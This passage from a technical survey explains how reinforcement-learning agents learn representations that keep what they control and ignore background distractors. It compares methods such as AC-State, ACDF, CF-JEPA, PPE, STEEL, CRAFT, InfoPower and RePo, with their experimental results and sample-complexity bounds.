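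- the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within D steps, and
- the policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous state and tries every action in every endogenous state.

The first condition excludes continuous control. In practice, it also excludes robots that handle many objects, because the number of combinations grows too large. The second condition excludes irreversible damage.

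In a test on a real robot arm, the researchers recorded 14,000 images over six hours while the arm moved at random among the positions of a 3 × 3 grid. A television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys moved around it. After training, they measured how well the codes predicted the arm's true position and how much the transitions between codes differed from the true ones.

| Method | Accuracy for the arm's position | Error in the transitions |
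|---|---|---|
| **AC-State** | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| **One-step inverse dynamics** | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| **Contrastive learning** | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| **Predicting the next image** | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| **Autoencoder** | 20.8% | 82.2% |

Both inverse methods discarded the background. The one-step model did worse because it merged the three positions in the middle row, the mistake the theory predicts for this grid and its walls.

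A second test used images of nine mazes side by side, with the agent in one and eight other agents moving at random in the rest. Some actions sent the agent back to its starting point, so a random policy reached less than a quarter of the maze. AC-State used its learned codes to plan routes to rarely visited places and reached all 68 states within 25,000 steps. With the other representations, the agent reached at most 25 states. AC-State needed about 80 available codes to get the transitions exactly right, so training came close to the smallest encoder but didn't find it.

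In a third test, the agent moved through photographs of a real house while the camera tilted up and down at random. AC-State kept the agent's location and removed more information about the tilt than the other methods did.

The recovered state can still lack information that a task needs. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that can move a red block and a blue block. AC-State keeps the blocks' positions but drops their colours, because colour doesn't affect how a block moves. A robot that has to fetch the red block would therefore need to get the colour from another source.

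### How multi-step prediction fails

Levine and colleagues found a gap in the second part of the proof. The prediction task can separate two states only if there is a starting state from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. They call the smallest such number the *witness distance*, and the original proof assumes it never exceeds D.

Their counterexample has four states. From a junction, one action sends the agent around a three-step loop, and the other sends it around a two-step loop. The agent has no further choice until it returns to the junction. It can get from any state to any other within three steps, so D is 3. Starting from the junction, it can be at the last stop of the long loop after two or four steps, and at the only stop of the short loop after one, three or four. Four is the smallest number of steps after which it could be at either stop, so if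 K is 3, the encoder can merge the two stops without making any prediction worse.

Levine and colleagues prove that the witness distance, if finite, is at most 2D² + D, or 21 steps in this example. They also construct cases in which the required horizon grows with the square of D.

In other cases no horizon is long enough. Suppose both loops take three steps. The agent then returns to the junction every three steps, whatever it does, so it can never reach the first and second stops of the same loop in the same number of steps. Once k is given, the encoder only has to show which loop the agent is on. AC-State therefore learns three codes, one for the junction and one for each loop. The left loop's code is sometimes followed by itself and sometimes by the junction's code, and an agent that plans with these codes can't predict which.

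### Adding a forward prediction

ACDF, the method that Levine and colleagues propose, uses the longer horizon and adds a second loss:

−log P(f(xₜ₊₁) | f(xₜ), aₜ)

This loss is zero only if the present code and the action determine the next code. Separate codes for the left loop's two stops meet this condition, but a single code for the loop doesn't. The forward loss alone is not enough, because an encoder that gives every observation the same code also reduces it to zero. The researchers prove that any encoder that minimises both losses gives a correct endogenous state, and that the smallest such encoder gives a minimal one. The longer horizon is still necessary, because in the four-state example both merged stops lead back to the junction, so the forward loss doesn't separate them.

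If the agent on the ring of six positions has to move at every step, its position alternates between odd and even numbers. Predicting its actions then cannot separate position 1 from position 4 at any horizon, and the forward loss is zero with the three merged codes. Under Levine and colleagues' definition, merging opposite positions is correct here, because whether the number is odd or even changes at every step regardless of the action and is therefore exogenous. But a robot that has to deliver a parcel to position 1 and not to position 4 needs to know whether its position is odd or even, just as it needs to see the traffic light.

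The researchers trained AC-State and ACDF 20 times each on the nine mazes and 20 times each on a similar environment with periodic movement. They counted a run as successful if the learned codes were good enough to plan a sequence of moves in advance. Both methods succeeded in every run on the mazes, but in the periodic environment AC-State succeeded in one run and ACDF in 19.

Levine and colleagues describe AC-State's failures as edge cases, because a single state where the agent can stay put should be enough for AC-State to work with K = D. The robot arm stays put whenever it runs into a wall, so the robot arm experiment could not have revealed the problem. However, in small simulations the forward loss also reduced the data and horizon needed in cases where AC-State already worked.

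The forward loss may be harder to minimize because the target codes keep changing while the encoder learns. The researchers considered predicting every action between the two images instead of only the first. This solves the example with two equal loops, but they found other cases where it fails.

### CF-JEPA: separate parts for control and background

AC-State and ACDF use finite lists of states, which suit nine arm positions better than continuous joint angles. *CF-JEPA* returns to one-step prediction with continuous encodings, but it divides each encoding into a controllable part zᶜ with 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part zᵘ with 64. It trains them with four losses:

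- **Forward prediction.** One network predicts the next zᶜ from the present zᶜ and the action. Another predicts the next zᵘ from the present zᵘ alone.
- **Inverse dynamics.** A network predicts the action from two successive values of zᶜ.
- **Adversarial loss.** Another network learns to predict the action from two successive values of zᵘ, while the encoder learns to make those predictions worse.
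- **Gaussian condition.** This is the same as in LeWM.

To reach a goal image, the agent tries out action sequences in the model and picks the one that brings zᶜ closest to the goal's zᶜ.

These losses do more to keep information about the agent out of zᵘ than to keep distractors out of zᶜ. As in SMWM, only the forward prediction discourages distractors in zᶜ.

The researchers compared CF-JEPA with LeWM and SMWM on four tasks: Reacher, PushT, moving a cube with a robot arm, and walking between two rooms. For the distractor tests, they trained and tested all three models with coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering anything important. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent reached its goal.

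| Task | Distractors | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reacher** | None | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | Two | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| **PushT** | None | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | Two | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| **Cube** | None | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| | Two | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| **Two rooms** | None | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | Two | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With two distractors, SMWM and CF-JEPA performed nearly equally on every task except Reacher. Both models use the inverse loss, so most of the improvement over LeWM on the other three tasks comes with that loss and doesn't require dividing the encoding.

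On Reacher, the variation in SMWM's encodings shrank to a single dimension when the rectangles appeared, and a decoder could no longer draw the arm from them. A decoder could still draw the arm from CF-JEPA's zᶜ. The researchers suggest that Reacher is harder because its thin arm covers few pixels.

Without distractors, CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM on Reacher and PushT. The researchers attribute this to the inverse loss, since SMWM also did worse. But they took the baselines' scores without distractors from the original papers, whose set-ups may have differed. When Ivashkov and colleagues ran LeWM's method themselves, it did about as well as SMWM on Reacher and scored only 0.59 on the cube task. The size of CF-JEPA's disadvantage without distractors is therefore uncertain.

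CF-JEPA did better on PushT with distractors than without. The researchers think this is because the Gaussian condition forces zᵘ to store something. Clean PushT images contain nothing uncontrollable, so some useful information may end up in zᵘ, where the planner can't use it. In support of this explanation, probes recovered the block's position and angle from zᶜ more accurately after training with distractors. The model trained with distractors also scored 0.87 on clean images.

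Adding rectangles widened CF-JEPA's lead over SMWM on two tasks. With 64 rectangles on PushT, CF-JEPA scored 0.57 and SMWM 0.27. With 32 in the two-room task, the scores were 0.82 and 0.46. SMWM's results varied widely between training runs because its encodings collapsed in some of them.

On the cube task, the two models stayed about equal even with 128 rectangles, at 0.70 for CF-JEPA and 0.73 for SMWM. The actions in this task directly set the gripper's position, so the agent needs to encode the goal image but hardly needs to see where the arm is now. The agent succeeded just as often when the researchers moved the camera so the robot was out of view.

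They therefore added a task in which the actions set the arm's joints and the agent has to see the arm. With 16 rectangles, CF-JEPA brought a cube to within 6 cm of its goal in 83% of trials, compared with 79% for SMWM. With a 2 cm limit, the rates were 35% and 22%. CF-JEPA's scores at the stricter limits varied by 10 to 17 percentage points across three training runs, so the size of this lead is uncertain too.

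SMWM has neither the divided encoding nor the Gaussian condition, while LeWM has the Gaussian condition but no inverse loss. The researchers didn't test a model that combines an inverse loss and the Gaussian condition with an undivided encoding, so we can't tell how much of CF-JEPA's advantage comes from separating the controllable part. CF-JEPA also assumes that uncontrollable things never affect controllable ones, which would be false if a person were working next to the robot.

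### Actions inferred from unlabelled video

Most videos don't record which actions the people or robots in them took. *Latent action models* are designed to infer those actions. An inverse model takes two successive frames, o and o′, and outputs a short code z, the latent action. A forward model then reconstructs o′ from o and z. Developers can use these codes in place of action labels to train robots.

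Without action labels, inverse dynamics no longer protects against distractors. Lee and colleagues point out that the forward model receives only the current observation o and the code z, so z must supply any new background detail in the next observation o′. If a car drives into view behind a robot arm, storing the car in z improves the reconstruction. They prove for linear models that if the background varies in every direction of the observation space, any code that minimises the reconstruction error depends on the next frame's background.

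They also tested LAPA, an existing nonlinear model, on recordings of the same robot movements with different simulated robot bodies. They inferred z from a first frame with one body and a next frame with another, then had the forward model predict the next frame from z and the first frame. If z contained only the movement, the predicted frame would show the first body, but it looked more like the next frame with the second body. Its similarity to that frame was 1.9 decibels below that of a normal reconstruction, compared with 7.3 decibels below for the next frame with the first body.

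In the linear model, the average strength of the interference is how often the exogenous state changes multiplied by how much the observation changes in response. The frequency depends on the video, but developers can reduce the response by using a vision encoder that is less sensitive to the background than raw pixels are.

Lee and colleagues analyse two further remedies. The first uses two recordings of the same movement with different backgrounds. The model infers z from one recording and uses it to reconstruct the next frame of the other, so details found in only one background are of little use. The second trains z to predict a target that stays nearly the same when the background changes, such as the true action for a small number of labelled frames. Let L be the average squared error of that prediction, and let η be the most that the target itself can change with the background, also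 as a squared distance. If W is the linear map from z to the target, the researchers prove that

E‖W(z − z̃)‖² ≤ 6L + 3η

where z and z̃ are the codes for the same movement with two different backgrounds. True actions don't depend on the background, so η is zero for them, and accurate predictions force the codes to agree in every direction that W preserves.

The proofs cover only linear models, but both remedies also worked in a nonlinear test on a small grid with a flickering bottom row. With either remedy, z stayed nearly the same regardless of the flicker, whereas without them it stored more of the flicker as the flicker grew brighter. The remedies also improved control in simulated tasks with visual distractors and reduced leakage in videos of real robots.

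Both remedies need more than ordinary video, either paired recordings or some action labels. Lee and colleagues suggest optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames, as a label-free target. An agent's movement produces the same optical flow in front of a plain wall as in front of a patterned one, but a passing car or a moving camera changes the flow, so η is small only when the background stays still.

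## What can be proved about learning under exogenous noise?

Levine and colleagues prove a guarantee for ACDF that assumes unlimited data, as does the one for AC-State, so neither shows how long a robot would have to practise. Other proofs give an upper limit on the experience an agent needs. Researchers want this limit to grow with S, the number of endogenous states, but not with the number of exogenous states.

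Suppose the delivery robot can be in 10 positions, and 20 background lights switch on and off independently. There are 10 × 2²⁰ = 10,485,760 combinations of position and lights. An agent that treats every combination as a separate state would need more than ten million steps to see each one once, although it only has 10 positions to learn about.

### Why earlier provable methods fail

Several earlier algorithms have guarantees for *block MDPs*, in which each image reveals the latent state and there is no separate exogenous part. Efroni and colleagues, who introduced the Ex-BMDP, show that these guarantees fail when the background is correlated over time.

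One such algorithm, HOMER, uses contrastive learning. It trains a model to tell real transitions from fake ones, in which the second image comes from a different transition. If a light usually stays on once it is on, an image with the light on is more likely to follow another image with the light on than one with it off. Storing the light's state therefore helps HOMER detect the fakes, and it can end up with a separate abstract state for each of the ten million combinations. Lights set at random at every step would not cause this problem, because their states in the first image would not help predict their states in the second.

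Other guarantees depend on the *Bellman rank*, which is the rank of a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the average error in the function's one-step predictions on the states the policy visits. If the table has low rank, a few rows determine all the others, so an agent can rule out the wrong functions by trying a few policies. Efroni and colleagues prove that the rank can grow in proportion to the number of exogenous states.

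One-step inverse dynamics and bisimulation can merge states that the agent needs to tell apart. This can also harm exploration, because an agent that confuses two places may never explore past one of them.

### Policy covers

An agent that doesn't yet know its reward can prepare by learning to reach every state. A set of policies Ψ is an *α-policy cover* for time step h if, for every latent state z,

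max over π in Ψ of P_h(z | π) ≥ max over all π of P_h(z | π) − α

In other words, some policy in the set reaches z almost as often as any policy could. A block MDP may need one policy for each latent state. In an Ex-BMDP, one for each endogenous state is enough, because no policy can change how often a pattern of lights occurs. The policy that is best for reaching position 7 is also best for reaching position 7 while the third light is on. The robot therefore needs 10 policies instead of 10 million.

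With a policy cover, the agent can learn to maximise any reward by working backwards. It uses the cover to reach the states at the last time step, learns the best action there, and then repeats this for each earlier step. Efroni and colleagues point out that this works even if the reward depends on the exogenous state. For example, the robot can explore without looking at the traffic light and later learn to stop when the light is red.

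### Predictive Path Elimination

Efroni and colleagues build such a cover with an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination (PPE). A *path* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. At each time step, PPE

1. extends every path it has kept by every possible action,
2. follows randomly chosen paths from the start and records the image at the end of each,
3. trains a classifier to predict from the image which path the agent took, and
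4. drops one of any two paths that the classifier can't tell apart.

Suppose the robot can stay or roll forward one metre. After two steps there are four possible paths. "Stay, roll" and "roll, stay" both end at one metre, so the best classifier gives each a probability of ½ given an image of the robot there. Their probabilities are equal for every image, so PPE drops one of them. For any other pair of paths, the probabilities differ by 0.5 on average, which is above PPE's threshold of 5/8 divided by the number of paths, or about 0.16 here. PPE therefore keeps one path for each of the three positions.

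The background doesn't help the classifier. As in inverse dynamics, the factors that depend on the exogenous state are the same for every candidate, so they cancel, provided the actions don't depend on the background. Fixing the paths in advance guarantees that the actions meet this condition.

Efroni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, PPE finds a policy cover after a number of episodes of order

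(SA)² H log(|F|/δ)

where A is the number of actions, H is the length of an episode and |F| is the number of classifiers that PPE can choose from. There are at most SA paths to compare at each step, the classifier needs a number of examples proportional to the square of that number, and PPE repeats the process for each of the H steps. For the robot with 10 positions, two actions, ten steps, a million classifiers and δ = 0.05, the algorithm's own formula gives about 140,000 episodes per time step. Replacing the 10 positions with the ten million combinations would multiply this by more than a trillion.

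The exogenous states can still affect the bound indirectly, since a more cluttered image may require a larger set of classifiers. But the bound depends only on the logarithm of the set's size. Going from a million classifiers to a trillion raises the natural logarithm from about 14 to about 28.

The main restriction is that the endogenous state must change almost deterministically. The transition probabilities may differ from those of a deterministic system by at most 1/(4SH) in total. This bound is 1/400 in the example, so the wheels may slip about once in 800 steps. Each episode must also begin in nearly the same endogenous state.

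### Tests of PPE

Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a *combination lock*, in which the agent must choose the right one of ten actions at every step. One wrong choice leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode, so a random sequence of H actions earns the full reward with probability 10⁻ᴴ. The observation also contained H exogenous bits, each of which flipped with probability 0.1 per step.

PPE solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. HOMER, an inverse-dynamics version of HOMER and a bisimulation method solved none of them within 500,000 episodes. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed, but a version with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar observations solved the two shortest. In a separate two-step test, HOMER learned to recognise the endogenous state when there was no exogenous noise, but its accuracy fell sharply with 100 exogenous bits added. This supports the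 paper's explanation that HOMER fails because of persistent noise, and not just because the lock is difficult.

In the second test, an agent moved around a 7 × 7 grid while five coloured ellipses drifted across the image. With 200,000 episodes per time step, PPE never merged two paths that led to different states. It failed to merge some paths that led to the same state, but in at most 0.03% of about 200,000 comparisons, and this error only makes exploration less efficient. Movement was deterministic in both tests, so they don't show how quickly PPE gets worse when its main assumption fails.

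### When actions have random results

PPE relies on a path always ending in the same place. Efroni and colleagues remove this restriction with ExoRL, an algorithm for their ExoMDP, where the agent receives d state variables instead of an image. Each variable has n possible values. At most k of the variables are endogenous, and the agent doesn't know which.

At each time step, ExoRL looks for a set of variables that are certainly endogenous and sufficient for a good policy cover. It uses only these variables to choose actions while exploring, since reacting to an exogenous variable would create correlations that could mislead later tests. It can't test all the variables before exploring, because an action may affect a variable only in a situation that is hard to reach. Some effects may also be too small to detect, so ExoRL doesn't try to classify every variable. The proof assumes that the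 agent can reach each endogenous state with probability at least η, unless it can't reach the state at all.

*Representation Learning with Multi-Step Inverse Kinematics* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) presents MusIK, an algorithm that works from images and allows movement to be random. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that the robot ends up a metre ahead 80% of the time if it rolls and 20% of the time if it stays. If it chose between the two with equal probability and is now a metre ahead, the probability that it rolled is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. The action it most likely took is therefore also the one most likely to get it there. MusIK uses this to build policies for reaching distant states, by predicting an action from the image at the time it was taken and a much later image.

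However, MusIK doesn't solve the problem of the background lights. Its guarantee is for block MDPs, so a light that tends to stay on has to count as part of the latent state, and S goes back up to ten million.

*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) proves the first result for Ex-BMDPs with random endogenous transitions and no list of variables. Its algorithm, SimGolf, needs a simulator that can return to any earlier observation, but only during training. Suppose an action earns 0 or 2 points with equal probability. The correct estimate of its value is 1, but each individual result differs from that by 1 point. SimGolf can return to the same state, repeat the action, and compare the estimate with the average result instead.

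The proof works because Ex-BMDPs have low *coverability*, which measures how much more often any policy can encounter a state and action than they appear in a single well-chosen set of data. Suitable data would contain every pair of endogenous state and action equally often, with the exogenous states as common as they naturally are. No policy can encounter any combination more than SA times as often as it appears in these data, because no policy controls the exogenous part. For the robot with 10 positions and two actions, SA is 20, however many lights there are.

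SimGolf is impractical to run because it has to search through all the value functions that fit the data. The same paper gives a more efficient algorithm, RVFS, but its guarantee holds only if the exogenous noise is weakly correlated over time and the value functions satisfy stronger assumptions.

### When the agent can't start again

A real robot may have nobody to reset it to its starting point. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows how it can still learn if its movements are deterministic. The algorithm, STEEL, repeats a fixed sequence of actions. Because there are finitely many endogenous states, the robot must eventually enter a cycle, which returns it to the same states without a reset.

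STEEL works out the length of the cycle from images. For each possible length, starting with the longest, it checks whether a classifier can distinguish images taken at one point in the cycle from images taken at the other points. The endogenous state is enough to distinguish them if the length is right, but the classifier will probably fail if the length is too long, because both groups then contain images of the same state. STEEL adds the new cycle to its map and chooses a sequence of actions that is certain to include an untried transition.

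The robot also has to wait for the background to change, or the classifier could recognise a place by a light that happened to be on. How long it waits depends on the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the current exogenous state has little influence on the later one. STEEL needs an upper bound on this time in advance. It has to recover the robot's position from the image but doesn't need to recover the exogenous state, so a lorry may hide the advertising screen.

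STEEL found the correct states and transitions in all 20 runs on each test. On the nine side-by-side mazes that Lamb and colleagues used for AC-State, it took about 41 million steps, whereas AC-State and ACDF had taken only thousands. Part of the difference is that STEEL's sample sizes must be large enough for the worst case. The earlier methods also used a neural network that favoured attention to a single maze, which STEEL did not. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that even rare random movements could make STEEL fail, because there is no reset to limit the damage.

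### When nobody recorded the actions

*Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, with exogenous noise, learning from videos without action labels can require exponentially more data than learning from recordings with actions. For example, if two robots move in a video and only one is the agent, it may be impossible to tell which one from the video alone.

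Data from a second agent can resolve this ambiguity. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) compares videos of two agents that behave differently in the same environment. The background changes in the same way in both sets of videos, but the controllable part changes differently.

Suppose agent A rolls forward 80% of the time and agent B 30% of the time, and there are equally many videos of each. The probability that an image of the robot a metre ahead comes from A is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. For an image of the robot still at the kerb, it is 22%. The best classifier therefore labels an image "A" exactly when the robot has moved, and ignores the background. The full algorithm, CRAFT, extends this idea to longer videos by grouping pairs of successive images according to how likely each agent was to produce them.

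Unlike the remedies that Lee and colleagues analyse, CRAFT needs neither action labels nor two recordings of the same movement. But the agents must behave differently in every state where they have a choice, the videos must include every possible transition often enough, and the endogenous state must change deterministically.

A further assumption is that neither agent reacts to the exogenous state. Levine and colleagues take this assumption from earlier work, which justifies it by arguing that experts don't base their decisions on noise. However, videos of drivers who stop at red lights would violate it.

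### How the bounds compare

In the table, L is the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders or classifiers, and ε is the permitted error, which the algorithms measure differently. For STEEL, D is the greatest number of steps between two endogenous states, N is a known upper limit on S, and t is the limit on the mixing time. The table leaves out constants and some smaller logarithms.

| Algorithm | Where the agent can restart | Random results of actions | Order of the bound |
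|---|---|---|---|
| **PPE** | One starting state | Very rarely | S²A²HL episodes |
| **ExoRL** | Random starting state | Yes | A polynomial in nᵏ, A, H and log d, times (1/ε² + 1/η²) episodes |
| **MusIK** (block MDPs only) | Random starting state | Yes | A²S¹⁰H⁴(AS³ + L)/ε² episodes |
| **SimGolf** | Any earlier observation | Yes | H⁵S³A³L/ε⁴ episodes |
| **STEEL** | Nowhere | No | (NDS²A + SAt + S²D/ε + St/ε)L steps |

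The number of videos CRAFT needs depends on the number of controllable states, how well the videos cover them, and the logarithm of the number of encoders. It doesn't depend explicitly on the number of exogenous states.

These are worst-case bounds, and some are probably much too high. With 10 endogenous states, the factor S¹⁰ in MusIK's bound is ten billion, and Mhammedi and colleagues say the bound's dependence on S, A and H is loose. The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting how long training will take. For example, halving the permitted error multiplies MusIK's bound by four and SimGolf's by 16.

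### What the theory leaves out

All these guarantees assume a finite number of endogenous states, and the bounds are useful only if that number is small. A robot arm with six joints has continuous positions. Even if we divide each joint's range into only 20 steps, the arm has 20⁶, or 64 million, endogenous states, more than all the combinations of position and lights in the first example.

Uncontrollable variables that affect the reward are also hard to handle. PPE can ignore the traffic light while exploring and account for it later, but ExoRL and SimGolf must include it in the endogenous state. Each additional binary variable of this kind can double S.

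Exogenous variables that act on the agent cause a more serious problem. A gust of wind that pushes the robot has to be endogenous in an Ex-BMDP, and its randomness then rules out STEEL and CRAFT, and PPE too unless gusts are extremely rare. Theories of inventory control start from the opposite assumption, that outside events drive the agent's own state. In an example from *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, a shop's next stock level is

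max(stock + order − demand, 0)

A shop's stock depends on both its orders and customer demand, which is exogenous. If it has 5 items, orders 3 more and faces a demand for 6, it has 2 left. In a similar model, Maran and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret that depends on the number of exogenous states. A bound that doesn't grow with this number is therefore possible only because exogenous states in an Ex-BMDP don't affect the part of the state the agent can control.

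The guarantees for images also require each image to reveal the endogenous state. According to Levine and colleagues, Wu and colleagues extended the theory in 2024 to cases where a limited number of recent images is enough to infer the state, but they did not bound the amount of data needed. Hidden exogenous states can also make learning harder if they affect the agent. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that learning with d unobserved exogenous states can be as hard as learning in a *linear mixture MDP* of dimension d, where the agent must learn the weights that combine d known transition models.

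## Can information limits make a model favour what it controls?

The guarantees for Ex-BMDPs require a small, finite number of endogenous states, which most robots don't have. Several methods for continuous control from images instead change how training rewards or penalises a world model for storing a piece of information. They use two ideas from information theory.

*Empowerment* is the largest mutual information between an agent's actions and later states that any way of choosing the actions can produce. For a single step from state s, it is

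max over π of I(aₜ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s)

Empowerment is the capacity of a communication channel whose input is the action and whose output is the next state. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the idea in a 2005 paper.

An *information bottleneck* keeps what predicts a target and discards the rest. For an input x, a target y and a compressed description z, it maximises

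I(z; y) − β I(z; x)

A larger β makes storage more expensive, so z has to leave out more.

### A switch, a light and a delayed button

Suppose a robot chooses "on" or "off" at random at each step, and a switch ends up in the chosen position 90% of the time. The switch is on half the time, so its entropy is one bit. For someone who knows the action, the remaining uncertainty is

H(switch | action) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

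The action therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the switch. No other way of choosing actions gives more, so 0.53 bits is also the robot's empowerment over the switch. A background light that goes on and off at random also has one bit of entropy, but the action carries no information about it.

If a model can store only one bit and is trained only to describe the image, its training does not favour the switch over the light. Adding a bonus for information about the action would favour the switch. So would a penalty on only the stored information that the model could not predict from the action, because the penalty would then apply to 0.47 bits for the switch and a full bit for the light.

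These figures depend on how the robot behaves. If it chooses "on" 90% of the time, its actions carry only 0.21 bits about the switch, and if it always chooses "on", they carry none. Empowerment stays at 0.53 bits because it is calculated for the way of choosing actions that gives the most information, but the lower figure applies to a model trained on recorded actions.

A one-step measure also misses delayed effects. Suppose a button starts a fan two steps later and nothing visible happens in between. The next image is the same whether or not the robot pressed the button, so the one-step information is zero. If the button always works and the robot presses it half the time, the two-step information is one bit. A complete description of the state would include that the fan is about to start, but the image doesn't show this.

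### InfoPower: control first

Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL*, build a Dreamer-style world model called InfoPower around a one-step empowerment term. It doesn't reconstruct images. It maximises the information that the latent state z carries about the image o, on the condition that the sum over time of

I(aₜ₋₁; zₜ | zₜ₋₁) + I(rₜ; zₜ) − I(zₜ; oₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

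reaches a minimum c₀. The first term is the empowerment term and the second is information about the reward. The third penalises whatever z takes from the new image that the model could not predict.

A multiplier λ enforces the minimum, c₀. While the sum is below c₀, λ rises and gives these three terms more weight relative to the image term. When the sum exceeds c₀, λ falls, and the model can use its remaining capacity to describe the image. The model is meant to learn what the actions affect and what predicts the reward before it learns the rest of the scene.

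InfoPower can't compute the empowerment term exactly, so it uses a lower bound:

I(aₜ₋₁; zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ≥ E[log q(aₜ₋₁ | zₜ, zₜ₋₁)] + H(π)

Here q is an inverse dynamics model and H(π) is the entropy of the policy. In the switch example, the best q for an encoder that stores the switch gives −0.47 + 1 = 0.53 bits. For an encoder that stores only the light, the best q gives −1 + 1 = 0 bits. The policy also receives a bonus for actions that can be inferred with q from their effects, which encourages the agent to explore what it can influence before it finds any reward.

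Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that maximising the empowerment term recovers everything the actions directly influence. Their proof shows that this information is enough to reach the maximum, but less can also be enough. SMWM's weak record of the block in PushT is probably an example. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also argue that distractors can't enter the latent state once the constraint holds, but this is true only if the latent state has no room left. Otherwise, the image term rewards storing the video.

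A third gap between the theory and the algorithm is that the bound treats z as a function of the image, but the algorithm also feeds the previous action into z. The inverse model could in principle recover the action from a copy stored in z without learning anything about the action's effects.

### InfoPower with videos in the background

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested InfoPower on simulated movement tasks with colour videos in the background. About a third of the videos showed a robot similar to the one the agent controlled. The table gives average scores on Walker Stand after a million steps, for video windows of two sizes in a 64 × 64 image. C-Dreamer is Dreamer with a contrastive loss in place of reconstruction.

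| Method | 32 × 32 video | 64 × 64 video |
|---|---|---|
| **InfoPower** | 650 ± 100 | 624 ± 80 |
| **C-Dreamer** | 590 ± 26 | 485 ± 86 |
| **DBC** | 390 ± 34 | 221 ± 24 |
| **Dreamer** | 240 ± 27 | 157 ± 10 |

C-Dreamer is the most informative comparison because, like InfoPower, it avoids reconstruction, but it has no empowerment term. The gap between the two is within the spread when the video occupies a small window and widens when the video fills the frame.

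The most direct test put a shifted copy of the agent's own body in the background. The copy looks just like the agent, so only the effects of the actions show which body the agent controls. InfoPower scored 278 on Walker Walk and 207 on Cheetah Run, while the best of three competitors scored 164 and 115. The empowerment term seems to help here, although all these scores are low out of a possible 1,000.

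With the greyscale driving videos from earlier studies, InfoPower's lead mostly disappeared. After 800,000 steps it scored 572 on Cheetah Run against 579 for TIA, and 787 on a finger-spinning task against 832 for DBC. It led on the other five tasks, but often by less than the spread between runs.

Removing the bonus from InfoPower's policy while keeping the empowerment term in its world model lowered the scores. The drop was largest in the first 200,000 steps of tasks with rare rewards, such as catching a ball in a cup. At least part of InfoPower's advantage therefore comes from better exploration rather than a cleaner latent state.

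### Two terms that pull in opposite directions

InfoPower rewards information about the image in one term and penalises it in another. *MInCo* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an information conflict and finds it in Dreamer too. In Dreamer, reconstruction raises a lower bound on the information the latent state shares with the image, while the KL term lowers an upper bound on it. On a plain background, most changes in the image follow from the action, so the model can predict them and the KL term stays small. A moving video background constantly adds changes the model can't predict. The KL term then pushes information out of the latent state, whether or not that information matters to the task.

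Contrastive losses like InfoPower's can also train the encoder to tell apart images that show the same state, because they treat images from other time steps as mismatches. A stuck Cheetah, for example, may hold the same pose for several steps.

MInCo instead matches the encodings of two slightly shifted copies of the same image, without using mismatched pairs. It increases the weight of the dynamics loss during training and adds an inverse dynamics loss to favour what the agent controls. The inverse dynamics loss seems necessary because both copies contain the same background, so matching their encodings does not push the model to discard it.

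### RePo: pay only for what predicts reward

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, remove the conflict by dropping the image term altogether. Their world model maximises the information that the latent states carry about the rewards, given the actions, and keeps the information they carry about the images below a limit ε. In practice it maximises the sum over time of

log q(rₜ | zₜ) − β [ KL( p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) ‖ q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) − ε ]

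where β rises if the KL divergence exceeds ε and falls otherwise. Apart from this adjustable weight, the objective is Dreamer's without the decoder. It limits information through the same kind of KL bound that Denoised MDP uses for x.

The KL term compares the latent state with a prediction that already uses the action, so storing the 90% switch takes only 0.47 bits, while storing the random light takes a full bit. The limit therefore favours controllable things to some extent, but only because they take fewer bits to store. If the switch doesn't help predict the reward, the model still does better without it. A traffic light that changes at random takes more bits, but it is worth storing if it predicts a large penalty.

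As in SMWM, a distractor that moves predictably costs almost nothing to store, so RePo has little reason to remove it.

The objective also does little to encourage storing information before it affects the reward. For example, VIBES has to store the countdown next to the traffic light, but RePo can wait and store the new colour when it appears, which takes about the same total information. Predicting the reward at each step requires only the present colour, so RePo may leave out the countdown even if it would help the agent plan.

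### RePo in simulation and on a real robot

On six simulated movement tasks with greyscale video backgrounds, RePo learned faster and reached higher scores than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP, DBC and two other methods. On plain backgrounds, it learned slightly more slowly than Dreamer but eventually matched it. Zhu and colleagues attribute the slower learning to rewards giving a sparser training signal than pixels.

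They also tested a wheeled robot that had to cross a furnished room, past two televisions playing random videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo reached the goal in 62.5% of trials and Dreamer in none. With only two training runs per method, the exact success rate is unreliable, but the test shows that the approach can work outside a simulator.

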